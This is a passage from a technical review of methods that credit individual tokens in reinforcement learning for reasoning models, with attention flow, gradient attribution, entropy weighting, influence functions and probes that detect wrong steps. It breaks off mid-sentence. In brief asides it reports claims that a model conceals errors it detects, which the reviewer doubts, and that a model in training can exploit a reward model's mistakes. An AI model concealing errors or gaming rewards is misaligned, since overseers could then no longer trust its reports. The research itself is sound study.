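They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 52.6% with plain GRPO to 63.1% with coupled credit. On questions from many subjects, it rose from 48.0% to 50.1%. Average gains on five mathematics benchmarks ranged from 2.1 to 3.8 points.

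### Following attention from the prompt to the answer

A token can attract a lot of attention from text that turns out to be a dead end. FlowTracer, which Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, tries to count only the attention that eventually leads to the answer. It treats tokens as points in a graph, with a link from token $i$ to every later token $k$ whose strength $W_{ik}$ is the attention that $k$ pays to $i$. Working backwards from the answer, it computes how much of each token's influence can reach the answer, then rescales the links:

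$$h(i) = \sum_{k > i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Suppose three later tokens attend to token $i$ with strengths 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The first belongs to an abandoned idea and has $h = 0$, the second has $h = 1$ and the third has $h = 0.5$. Then $h(i) = 0 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25$, and the rescaled link strengths are 0, 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1. The link to the abandoned idea drops to 0 even though it had the strongest attention. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the prompt through these links and ranks the tokens by how much passes through them. As before, it multiplies the advantage of the top 40% by 1.5.

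Recovering the attention weights takes one additional run over each finished answer, and the whole calculation adds only 2.1% to 4.5% to the time of a training step.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The coupled-credit column comes from Li and colleagues, and the other columns come from Dong and colleagues. The two papers share several authors and most of their GRPO scores.

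| Model and length limit in tokens | GRPO | Random tokens | Uncertain tokens | Coupled credit | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 1,024 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 8,192 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 47.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 1,024 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 8,192 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 49.2 | – | 52.5 |

FlowTracer beats GRPO by 2.1 to 4.0 points. Its lead over coupled credit is only 0.2 points in two of the three settings where both have scores, and 0.1 points on Countdown. Dong and colleagues report larger leads because their attention baseline is a weaker version of the earlier method. For the larger model with long answers, that baseline averaged 50.9%, the same score as choosing tokens at random.

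Following the whole path to the answer has therefore added little to training so far, except perhaps when answers are long. Some baselines also look unreliable. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the scores for random tokens and for uncertain tokens are identical on all five benchmarks, probably because of a copying error.

#### What the flow scores pick out

To check whether high-flow tokens matter, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens in answers to school mathematics problems and had the model regenerate the rest. The final answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5% with random tokens and 14.9% with the tokens with the least flow. This is good evidence that the ranking tracks influence on the answer, although the test blocks the same attention links used to compute the ranking.

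The highest-ranked tokens are mostly punctuation, line breaks, variable names and mathematical operators. When Dong and colleagues applied the bonus only to high-flow delimiters such as punctuation, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 38.8%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 39.4% for the full method. When they applied it only to high-flow content words, the model reached 37.6%. Dong and colleagues suggest that punctuation collects information from the preceding clause and passes it on. That may be right, but a program can find punctuation without computing flow scores. Giving the same bonus to randomly chosen punctuation marks would show whether the scores contribute to this part of the gain.

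The method also uses very little of the information in the scores. Weighting tokens in proportion to their flow reduced average accuracy to 28.7%, far below GRPO, because a few tokens account for most of the flow. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 reduced accuracy to 33.3%. Accuracy depends just as much on the share of tokens that receive the bonus. With the larger model, giving the bonus to the top 40% produced 43.4%, but the top 20% and the top 60% produced 40.1% and 40.2%, less than a point above GRPO. Li and colleagues found a similar peak at 40%. Both papers compare these settings on the benchmarks used for their main results, so the reported gains probably include some luck in the choice of settings.

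### Dividing a reward among tokens with gradients

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, a separate model that other researchers have trained to score each step of a solution. Their method, P2T, explains that model's score instead of the model in training. For each token of a step, it asks how much the score $R$ would change if a meaningless null token took its place. A first-order approximation gives all the effects from one forward and one backward pass:

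$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^{\top} (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here $E$ is the list of token vectors, $e_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $e_\varnothing$ is the vector of the null token. For example, if the vectors had two entries, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a difference of (0.4, 0.5) would give an estimated effect of $0.20 - 0.10 = 0.10$. Like other gradient-based estimates, this one can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a token.

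P2T then adds a bonus to the step's reward $R_s$, in proportion to each token's share of the total effect:

$$R_i = R_s + 0.5\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\,R_s$$

For a step with a reward of 1 and three tokens with effects of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the token rewards are 1.3, 1.1 and 1.1. P2T then adds these rewards to the GRPO advantage. Adding rather than multiplying lets it penalise a bad step in a correct answer. If the GRPO advantage is 1 and a step with the same shares has a reward of −1, its most influential token would have an advantage of $1 - 1.3 = -0.3$.

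Wu and colleagues trained four text models and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-1.7B appears twice because it can answer with or without long reasoning.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with long reasoning | 66.7 | 69.2 |
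| Qwen3-1.7B, without | 47.8 | 53.0 |

Plain GRPO doesn't use a process reward model, so these gains come from both the extra model and the attribution. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that separates the two, giving every token in a step the same process reward raised accuracy from 48.0% to 50.6%, and dividing the reward among the tokens according to their attribution raised it to 53.8%. P2T also averaged 40.7% on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for PRIME and 38.4% for SPRO, two other methods that reward individual tokens.

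Attribution contributes 3.2 points, which is surprisingly large for such a small change to the rewards. The shares within a step add up to 1, so in a step of 50 tokens the bonus raises the average token's reward by only 1%. A few tokens may get a much larger increase, but an effect this large needs a control that shuffles the bonuses among each step's tokens, and the main experiments don't include one. They also don't compare P2T with a version that gives the bonus to the most uncertain tokens.

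P2T also ignores the direction of each effect. In the example, the token with an effect of −0.1 lowered the step's score but received the same bonus as the token that raised it by 0.1. Using the signs reduced accuracy to 52.6%. The choice of null token mattered more. Accuracy was 53.8% with a padding token, 51.4% with a vector of zeros, and 50.3% with the token that marks the end of a response, which was slightly worse than using no attribution.

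Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, use gradients without a process reward model. They measure how sensitive the probability of the written final answer is to each earlier token:

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$ is the negative log-probability of the final answer, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. GRAIL takes the logarithms of the scores, limits extreme values, and uses the results to weight the advantage. It also replaces some of the weights with hand-set values. For example, the answer's own tokens get low scores, so GRAIL gives them the maximum weight.

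Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 3.6 points higher than with GRPO. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B rose from 36.7% to 47.8%. That benchmark has 30 problems and each model tried them three times, so the difference is ten more correct attempts out of 90. A significance test over all pairs of models and benchmarks gave $p = 1.3 \times 10^{-8}$. The test treats the pairs as independent, but all six scores for a model come from the same trained model. It therefore shows that the gains are consistent across benchmarks, but doesn't show that they would reappear if someone repeated the training.

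Other researchers have used similar signals where an answer earns several rewards. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) considers database queries in which only the selected column is wrong. An earlier method credited the entire query, including the wrong column, because the query earned its other rewards. The paper's method runs the model over the finished query twice, with and without the information one verifier used, and assigns that verifier's reward to the tokens whose probabilities change most. *AnchorCredit* (2026) uses the model's attention to link each reward to the sentences that produced the relevant part of the output.

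### Random and reversed weights

Pala and colleagues cite studies from 2019 to argue that attention does not reliably indicate causal effect. Li and colleagues accept that attention maps are not complete causal explanations, and use them only to locate influential positions. This is reasonable if the goal is a better model, since a training signal can be useful without being a faithful explanation. But if the gains don't depend on the explanation's accuracy, there is little reason to expect better explanations to increase them.

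The simplest alternative explanation is that any uneven weighting helps, perhaps by making updates less uniform or effectively larger. In mathematics, there is good evidence against this for attention weights. Li and colleagues gave the bonus to random tokens and got no gain with the smaller model and 0.2 points with the larger one. Giving it to the bottom 40% of tokens reduced the larger model's average from 39.4% to 32.5%. Giving it to every token produced 39.8%, so the size of the updates doesn't explain the result. The evidence is weaker in Countdown, where random tokens produced 2.4 of the 10.5 points gained.

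The direction of the weighting seems to matter less in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which weights tokens by attention entropy, a measure of how widely a token spreads its attention. One schedule emphasised low-entropy tokens early in training and high-entropy tokens later, and another did the opposite. They averaged 37.15% and 36.85% respectively, both well above the 34.39% for uniform weights. This result is hard to reconcile with any explanation of why a model should learn from low-entropy tokens first.

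In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), however, reversing the weights, which were based on the model's confidence, removed the gain on logic puzzles. Each new weighting scheme therefore needs to be compared with its own reversed and random versions, and success with one scheme is weak evidence that another will work.

Few researchers have checked how much results vary between training runs. Of the 15 papers on reasoning that Zhang audited in detail, only one repeated its training. Without such repeats, a difference of 0.2 points between methods can't be distinguished from chance, and even a gain of two points could be partly luck. The models above are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether larger models, which may already waste fewer steps, would benefit as much.

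### Entropy and process rewards

Entropy is the main alternative to these weights. It measures how uncertain the model was when it chose a token, and the model already computes the necessary probabilities. *ERPO* (2026) describes a widely used rule that keeps the training signal only for the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. The rule doesn't identify what caused the answer. In Li and Dong's comparisons, a bonus for high-entropy tokens added at most 1.1 points in mathematics and sometimes reduced accuracy.

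A more carefully designed version did much better. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, began by defining what an ideal weight should measure. At each position, the model could choose among several next tokens, and each choice $x$ leads to some probability $Q(x)$ of a correct answer. The forking value is the variance of that probability:

$$\nu = \text{Var}_{x}\,Q(x) = C\,\kappa$$

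The factor $C$ is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, and $\kappa$ measures how much the outcome changes when they do. If the model is equally likely to choose a token that leads to success 90% of the time and one that leads to success 10% of the time, then $C = 0.5$, $\kappa = 0.32$ and $\nu = 0.16$. If both tokens lead to success half the time, the choice doesn't affect the success rate and $\nu = 0$. The expected forking values in an answer add up to $V(1 - V)$, where $V$ is the model's success rate on the problem, so the total is 0.25 for a problem that the model solves half the time.

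The probabilities for the next token give $C$ directly, but $\kappa$ requires many continuations. Zhao and colleagues estimated it once, on Qwen3-8B-Base. They found that it was roughly the same for tokens at different uncertainty ranks, apart from the most uncertain 0.25%, where it was about six times higher. They concluded that $C$ alone was a good enough guide, and that it fell exponentially with a token's uncertainty rank. CreditFilter therefore uses the weight

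$$w(q) = \max\big(2^{-q/\lambda},\, \varepsilon\big)$$

where $q$ is the token's rank within its own answer, from near 0 for the most uncertain to 1 for the least. In wrong answers $\lambda$ is 0.14 and there is no floor $\varepsilon$, so a token 14% of the way down the ranking gets half the maximum weight, and one 28% of the way down gets a quarter.

Averaged over three runs, the trained model beat DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, by 7.7 points on MATH500, 10.5 on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025. In the first run, it also beat the 20% rule by 4 to 5 points. These gains are larger than those from attention, though the training setups differ too much for a direct comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that their uneven weights changed the model's output probabilities up to 2.3 times as much as uniform weights did, without moving its parameters further. A weighting scheme can therefore look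 better after a fixed number of steps partly because it trains faster. CreditFilter trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO in the same number of steps, but it still scored higher when Zhao and colleagues compared the two at equal numbers of tokens.

Zhao and colleagues made a causal measurement once and used it to justify a training rule that doesn't require explaining each answer. Computing attention scores on every batch makes sense only if they improve training beyond what such a rule achieves alone. An experiment to test this would train the same model on the same number of tokens with CreditFilter, with FlowTracer and with both, after tuning each equally.

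Process reward models are a different kind of competitor because they assess whether each step is correct. Neither attention nor entropy can do that, so a token that strongly supports a wrong intermediate conclusion still gets a bonus if the final answer is correct. Zhang argues that process reward models are a form of credit assignment, since they spread the final reward over the steps. Developers can train them without human labels by checking how often continuations from each step succeed. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) notes that they require large-scale annotation or a lot of sampling, and that a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. These problems also affect P2T. With a weaker process reward model, its accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 50.0% instead of 53.8%.

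*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) makes the broader criticism that methods based on attention, entropy and similar signals estimate a token's importance entirely from "intrinsic heuristics". The verifier's result determines whether a token's update is positive or negative, but nothing outside the model confirms that the emphasised tokens were responsible for that result.

### Tracing an answer to its training examples

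Attribution to training examples works on a different part of the problem: what the model learns from, rather than how strongly it learns from each token. Influence functions estimate the effect of giving an example $z$ slightly more weight. With $\theta$ for the trained model's parameters, $L$ for the training loss and $f$ for the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a correct answer, the formula is

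$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the example's loss, which determines the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss, which describe how strongly the rest of the data resists movement in each direction. The inverse of $H$ converts the pull into a shift in the parameters, and the first factor converts that shift into a change in $f$. In a model with one parameter, if the example's gradient is 2 and $H$ is 4, each unit of extra weight on the example would shift the parameter by −0.5. If the gradient of $f$ is −3, $f$ would rise by 1.5.

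For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. For language models, they usually use eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, EK-FAC builds the large matrix from two smaller ones, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then rescales the resulting directions to fit the data better. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of about 280 trillion entries with two of about 17 million each.

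In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to find out what models rely on when they reason. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked pretraining documents totalling 2.5 billion tokens by their influence on the answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and were mostly different for each question.

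For mathematics, the answers rarely appeared in the most influential documents. A document that influenced one problem tended to influence others of the same type, and many of these documents demonstrated a procedure, such as a formula or code. This suggests that the models had learned methods from the data rather than only retrieving solutions. Ruis and colleagues studied models that predate current reasoning models, and they didn't retrain any to confirm that the influential documents were necessary.

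### Choosing reasoning data by influence

Later researchers have used influence functions to study the worked solutions that developers use for fine-tuning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) finds that difficult mathematics examples and easy coding examples help across both subjects. It also finds that exploratory passages in long chains of thought, which some researchers had treated as overthinking, improve performance. Developers could therefore keep such passages in the training data. However, the estimates cover only the MLP parameters and treat attention as fixed, although attention probably matters a great deal for reasoning.

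Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, go further and prune the training set, judging the quality of each chain-of-thought example by its influence on later accuracy. On mathematical reasoning, pruning by influence consistently worked better than pruning by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, or by embeddings, which measure how similar texts are. The result holds within a model family. An example's value may depend on what the model already knows, in which case a developer would have to recalculate the scores for each new family.

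These baselines test whether influence is better than other automatic scores, but a simpler rule might explain its success. If influence mostly favours long, difficult solutions, a developer could select those directly. Comparing the chosen examples with random ones of the same length and difficulty would show whether influence scores capture anything beyond those two properties.

Influence functions are harder to use in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, each example is a fixed text whose gradient researchers can compute once. In reinforcement learning, an example is only a question, and its gradient depends on the solutions that the current model generates and the rewards they earn. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) identifies this as the main difficulty in selecting such data by influence, because each estimate normally requires new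 solutions. Its off-policy approach estimates influence from solutions that the current model did not generate. These estimates can become outdated as the model learns. A question that is very useful for training a weak model may provide no training signal for a stronger one, because every token's advantage is zero when all the solutions in a group are correct.

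## Detecting wrong steps from the model's internal state

Attention and gradient scores can show which steps influenced an answer, but an influential step may still be wrong. To check whether a step is right, a developer can either ask a person or a stronger model, or train a probe to predict the step's correctness from the model's activations. A probe needs very little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations as it writes. But a probe can only work if the activations contain information about correctness, and it may learn to detect something else instead, such as the difficulty of the problem.

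### Training a probe to recognise correct answers

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, checks it and then tries another approach, so one chain of thought can contain several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these answers to train probes on six open reasoning models. They split each chain wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the intermediate answer from each part and compared it with the known solution. The probe's input was $e_i$, the last-layer activations at the final token of part $i$, and its output was

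$$p_i = \sigma\big(\text{ReLU}(e_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so $p_i$ is an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to raise $p_i$ for correct answers and lower it for wrong ones, weighting the two groups to compensate for their unequal sizes. For many of the best probes, a single weighted sum of the activations was enough, without the middle layer.

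Researchers usually measure such probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two wrong answers have error scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

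For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.82 on school mathematics, 0.84 on the MATH competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. They were well calibrated, meaning roughly 80% of the answers with an estimate of 0.8 were correct. The probe trained on MATH worked equally well on school mathematics, but its AUROC on logic puzzles was only 0.63. On the harder AIME problems, its AUROC was 0.76, and the average gap between its estimates and the actual success rate grew from 0.03 to 0.28.

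Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of each part, but about 77% of the answers in the training data were correct, so always predicting "correct" would do almost as well. AUROC isn't inflated by this imbalance, since it depends only on how the probe ranks correct answers relative to incorrect ones.

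### Stopping when the answer looks right

A probe can save computation by stopping the model once an intermediate answer is likely to be correct. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues stopped the same 8-billion-parameter model at the first answer whose estimated probability of being correct exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the model wrote 19% fewer tokens and accuracy stayed at 88.6%. With 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer and accuracy was 88.2%. For a similar number of tokens, stopping with the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, while always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5%.

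Other stopping rules, such as Dynasor-CoT and DEER, do not need a trained probe. Dynasor-CoT prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops when consecutive answers agree. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at words such as "wait" and stops when the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes this confidence as the geometric mean of the highest token probability at each position in the trial answer. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

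Both rules interrupt the model to request an answer, which takes extra computation. *SpecExit* (2025) finds that the wording of the request also matters. A phrase such as "Final Answer is" produces a usable answer in mathematics, but in coding tasks the model keeps writing. The paper's own method avoids the request by predicting from the activations when to stop. Another weakness of token probabilities is that reasoning models tend to be overconfident in wrong answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that this overconfidence grows as the reasoning gets longer. A probe trained on correctness labels can learn to correct for this overconfidence, at least on problems similar to those in its training data.

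The results on MATH may also be too optimistic. *ChainSearch* (2026) points out that the benchmark was public before developers trained these models, so a probe may partly detect memorised answers. Early stopping makes reasoning shorter, but it didn't make the answers more accurate in these experiments. To improve accuracy, a developer would have to find the wrong step or choose a better solution.

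### What a correctness probe detects

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from the last token of a solution whether its final answer was wrong. On 200 new problems, their probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for asking the model how confident it was and 0.82 for checking how far five separate solutions agreed. Probes for other models did worse, with AUROCs of 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

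For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the activations from the first step alone reached an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier given only the text of that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors early and conceals them. A simpler explanation is that the activations also contain information about the question, which the text classifier lacked, so the probe could score well by detecting hard questions.

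Each model attempted 50 problems five times each, and right and wrong solutions to the same problem were compared to control for difficulty. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48 and correct ones 0.28, so the probe was detecting more than difficulty. For the distilled reasoning model, wrong solutions did not score significantly higher than correct ones, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

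This could explain why the probe was bad at choosing between solutions. Yuan and colleagues generated 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one to which the probe gave the lowest error score. Qwen2.5-3B was then right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote and 88% for always picking a correct solution when there was one. A probe can get a high AUROC across many problems mainly by separating hard problems from easy ones, which doesn't help it choose between 12 attempts at the same problem.

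*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) finds a similar limitation with errors that researchers planted in a model's context. A linear probe detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer. A developer who intervened whenever the probe detected an error would therefore sometimes interrupt a model that was about to recover from it.

#### Finding the step where recovery fails

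The most careful test of whether probes can locate a failure comes from Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They studied two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. They divided each chain into steps of at least 400 tokens and had the model write up to 16 continuations from various points. The share of continuations that end in a correct answer estimates $V_t$, the probability of success after step $t$. The best chance that remains anywhere from that point onwards is

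$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

A chain becomes unrecoverable at the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Suppose the success rates after steps 0 to 5 are 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0 and 0, where step 0 is the question before any reasoning. The values of $V_t^*$ are then 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, so the chain becomes unrecoverable at step 4. Step 2 does not count, even though its success rate is 0, because 40% of the continuations from step 3 succeeded.

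This definition separates three kinds of failure. In the first, which was the most common, the problem is beyond the model from the start, and the remedy is more training or a stronger model. In the second, the chain stays recoverable to the end but still finishes with a wrong answer, and the remedy is another attempt. In the third, one step ruins a solution that could have succeeded, and the remedy is to return to an earlier step.

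A probe trained on final answers had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. But a classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking and the length of sentences, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The activations therefore added some information, but the gain in AUROC was less than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues set in advance as a meaningful improvement. For the larger model, the probe classified 81% of the chains ruined by a single step as probably correct, compared with 47% of those that had stayed recoverable.

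No single probe located the ruinous step better than a rule that picks a late step based only on the chain's length. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically for this task did worse than that rule in all ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule, but only with one of two training settings. The task is difficult partly because $V_t^*$ depends on what the model writes later, so the activations up to a given step may not determine it. Detecting a sentence that contains a false calculation is a different task and could be easier. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) tries to find factual errors in individual steps from how a step's average activations change from layer to layer.

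### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

A probe gives a score without explaining what went wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to get both from attribution graphs. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), assumes that correct and incorrect steps leave different patterns in the graph, much as a working program and a faulty one leave different execution logs. They developed it at Meta for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model without reasoning training, in four stages:

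1. They replaced the MLP in every layer with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time.
2. For each reasoning step, they built an attribution graph at the step's last token.
3. They pruned the graph to the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then summarised it as a list of numbers.
4. They trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

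The numbers fall into three types. The first describes the graph as a whole, such as how many features remain after pruning and how uncertain the next-token prediction is. The second describes the features, including how active they are, how much influence they have and which layers they come from. The third describes the connections, such as the density of the graph and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

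Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and the school word problems in GSM8K. Their baselines included several measures of the model's uncertainty and two probes. The table follows their paper in multiplying AUROC by 100, so guessing would score 50. It also gives average precision, explained below, as a percentage. The best baseline may differ between columns.

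| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best baseline | Average precision, CRV | Average precision, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 28.92 | 5.59 |
| School word problems | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 14.3 | 10.80 |

Precision is the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, and average precision is the average of that share as the classifier flags more of the errors. Average precision can be very low even when AUROC is high, because correct steps vastly outnumber wrong ones. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong. To catch 114 of these (95%), CRV also has to flag 37.09% of the 9,880 correct steps, which is about 3,660 false alarms. Only 3% of the steps it flags would be wrong. With a stricter threshold, CRV raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

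When Zhao and colleagues plotted the steps by their graph statistics, the wrong steps fell among correct ones, but some correct steps fell in a region with no wrong ones. CRV can therefore identify many steps as correct more easily than it can pick out the errors.

#### How much the graph contributes

Removing the statistics about connections reduced the AUROC on arithmetic from 92.47 to 90.89, while removing those about individual features reduced it to 88.31. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from which features are active and how strongly, rather than from how they are connected. Subhnil and colleagues found some support for this. Their classifier, which didn't use a graph, was better at distinguishing problems beyond the model's ability from solutions ruined by a single step when it used transcoder activations instead of ordinary ones. A classifier trained directly on transcoder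 activations would therefore be a useful comparison for CRV, and it would avoid the most compute-intensive part of the method.

The graph can also predict an error before it appears. When Zhao and colleagues built it at the last token of the previous step, the AUROC on arithmetic was still 85.95. This could mean that the model has already begun a faulty calculation, or that the graph reflects the difficulty of the next step. However, CRV still outperformed the baselines among expressions with the same number of operators, so the overall difficulty of the expression does not explain its advantage.

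#### Repairing an order-of-operations error

In one example, Llama had to evaluate $(7*((5+9)+7))$. It correctly began with $5 + 9 = 14$. The brackets require it to add 7 next, but it multiplied first:

| | Original | With one feature switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Step 2 | 7 × 14 = 98 | 14 + 7 = 21 |
| Step 3 | 98 + 7 = 105 | 7 × 21 = 147 |

CRV flagged the second step. The statistics that mattered most to the classifier led Zhao and colleagues to an unusually active feature in the last layer, feature 91814, which is associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the error and set the feature's activation to zero. The model then did the addition first and reached the correct answer, 147.

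They also corrected an error by amplifying a multiplication feature. Given $(-(5+(4*9)))$, the model correctly calculated 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. With the feature amplified, it multiplied −1 by 41 and answered −41.

These repairs show that the features influenced the errors. But a feature in the last layer is very close to the output, so switching it off may only have made the word "Multiply" less likely, leaving addition as the obvious alternative, without correcting how the model handles brackets. Lowering that word's probability directly would be an easy test. Two selected examples also can't show how often the change would repair an error or damage a correct step.

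#### Transfer and computation

CRV's error patterns are specific to each task. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 57.04 on word problems, below the best baseline's 62.55, and one trained on Boolean logic scored 44.37, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restored the score on word problems to 70.62. The classifier can therefore learn several error patterns at once, but a developer would need labelled errors from every kind of task.

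CRV also needs far more computation than a probe. Zhao and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs to train the transcoders, and CRV builds a separate graph for every step. They describe it as a scientific instrument that requires too much computation to be a practical verifier. They left out reasoning models because searching and backtracking would make individual steps harder to study. Nobody therefore knows whether the same patterns appear in the long reasoning chains where a verifier would be most useful.

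### Why its probe baselines scored so badly

The two probes that Zhao and colleagues compared with CRV had AUROCs between 53 and 56, barely better than guessing. But Zhang and colleagues reported 84 for the probe on MATH, and Yuan and colleagues reported 95 for their best probe. Several differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

One possible explanation is the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that CRV uses, and it did much worse than their probe on a reasoning model built from the same base. But Yuan and colleagues got 81 with a Llama model of the same size, so the choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

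The probes also had different tasks. Zhang's and Yuan's probes judged an intermediate answer or a whole solution, and the difficulty of the problem helps to predict both. CRV's baselines judged single steps, nearly all of which were correct. The Boolean data contained only about 250 wrong steps out of more than 126,000, and a probe with thousands of input features can learn little from so few. Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer label, but Zhao and colleagues did not include such a weight in the settings they searched over.

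The selected layers suggest that the probes weren't trained well. For Boolean logic and word problems, both probes did best on layer 0, where the activations represent individual tokens and the model has not yet computed anything. Averaged over a step, these activations contain little more information than which words the step used. The model's later layers probably contained at least as much information about its errors as the words did.

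The arithmetic results give a stronger reason to think that the probes missed available information. The best baseline, Energy, reduces the logits at a step's last token to a single number and had an AUROC of 76.45. The model computes those logits from its last-layer activations at the same token, so the activations must contain at least as much information about errors as the Energy score. Yet the linear probe scored only 54.22. CRV is still well ahead of Energy, but its advantage over a well-trained probe is probably smaller than the gap in the table. A fairer comparison would use the same step labels, give the rare errors more weight and include a classifier based on features of the text.

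### Reading the intermediate results

Another way to detect a wrong step is to find out what the model has computed and compare it with what it writes. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translates activations into words that the model may be about to use. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in a function's inputs affect its outputs. For each layer $\ell$, the method calculates how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at one position would alter the final layer at that position and later ones, then averages the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

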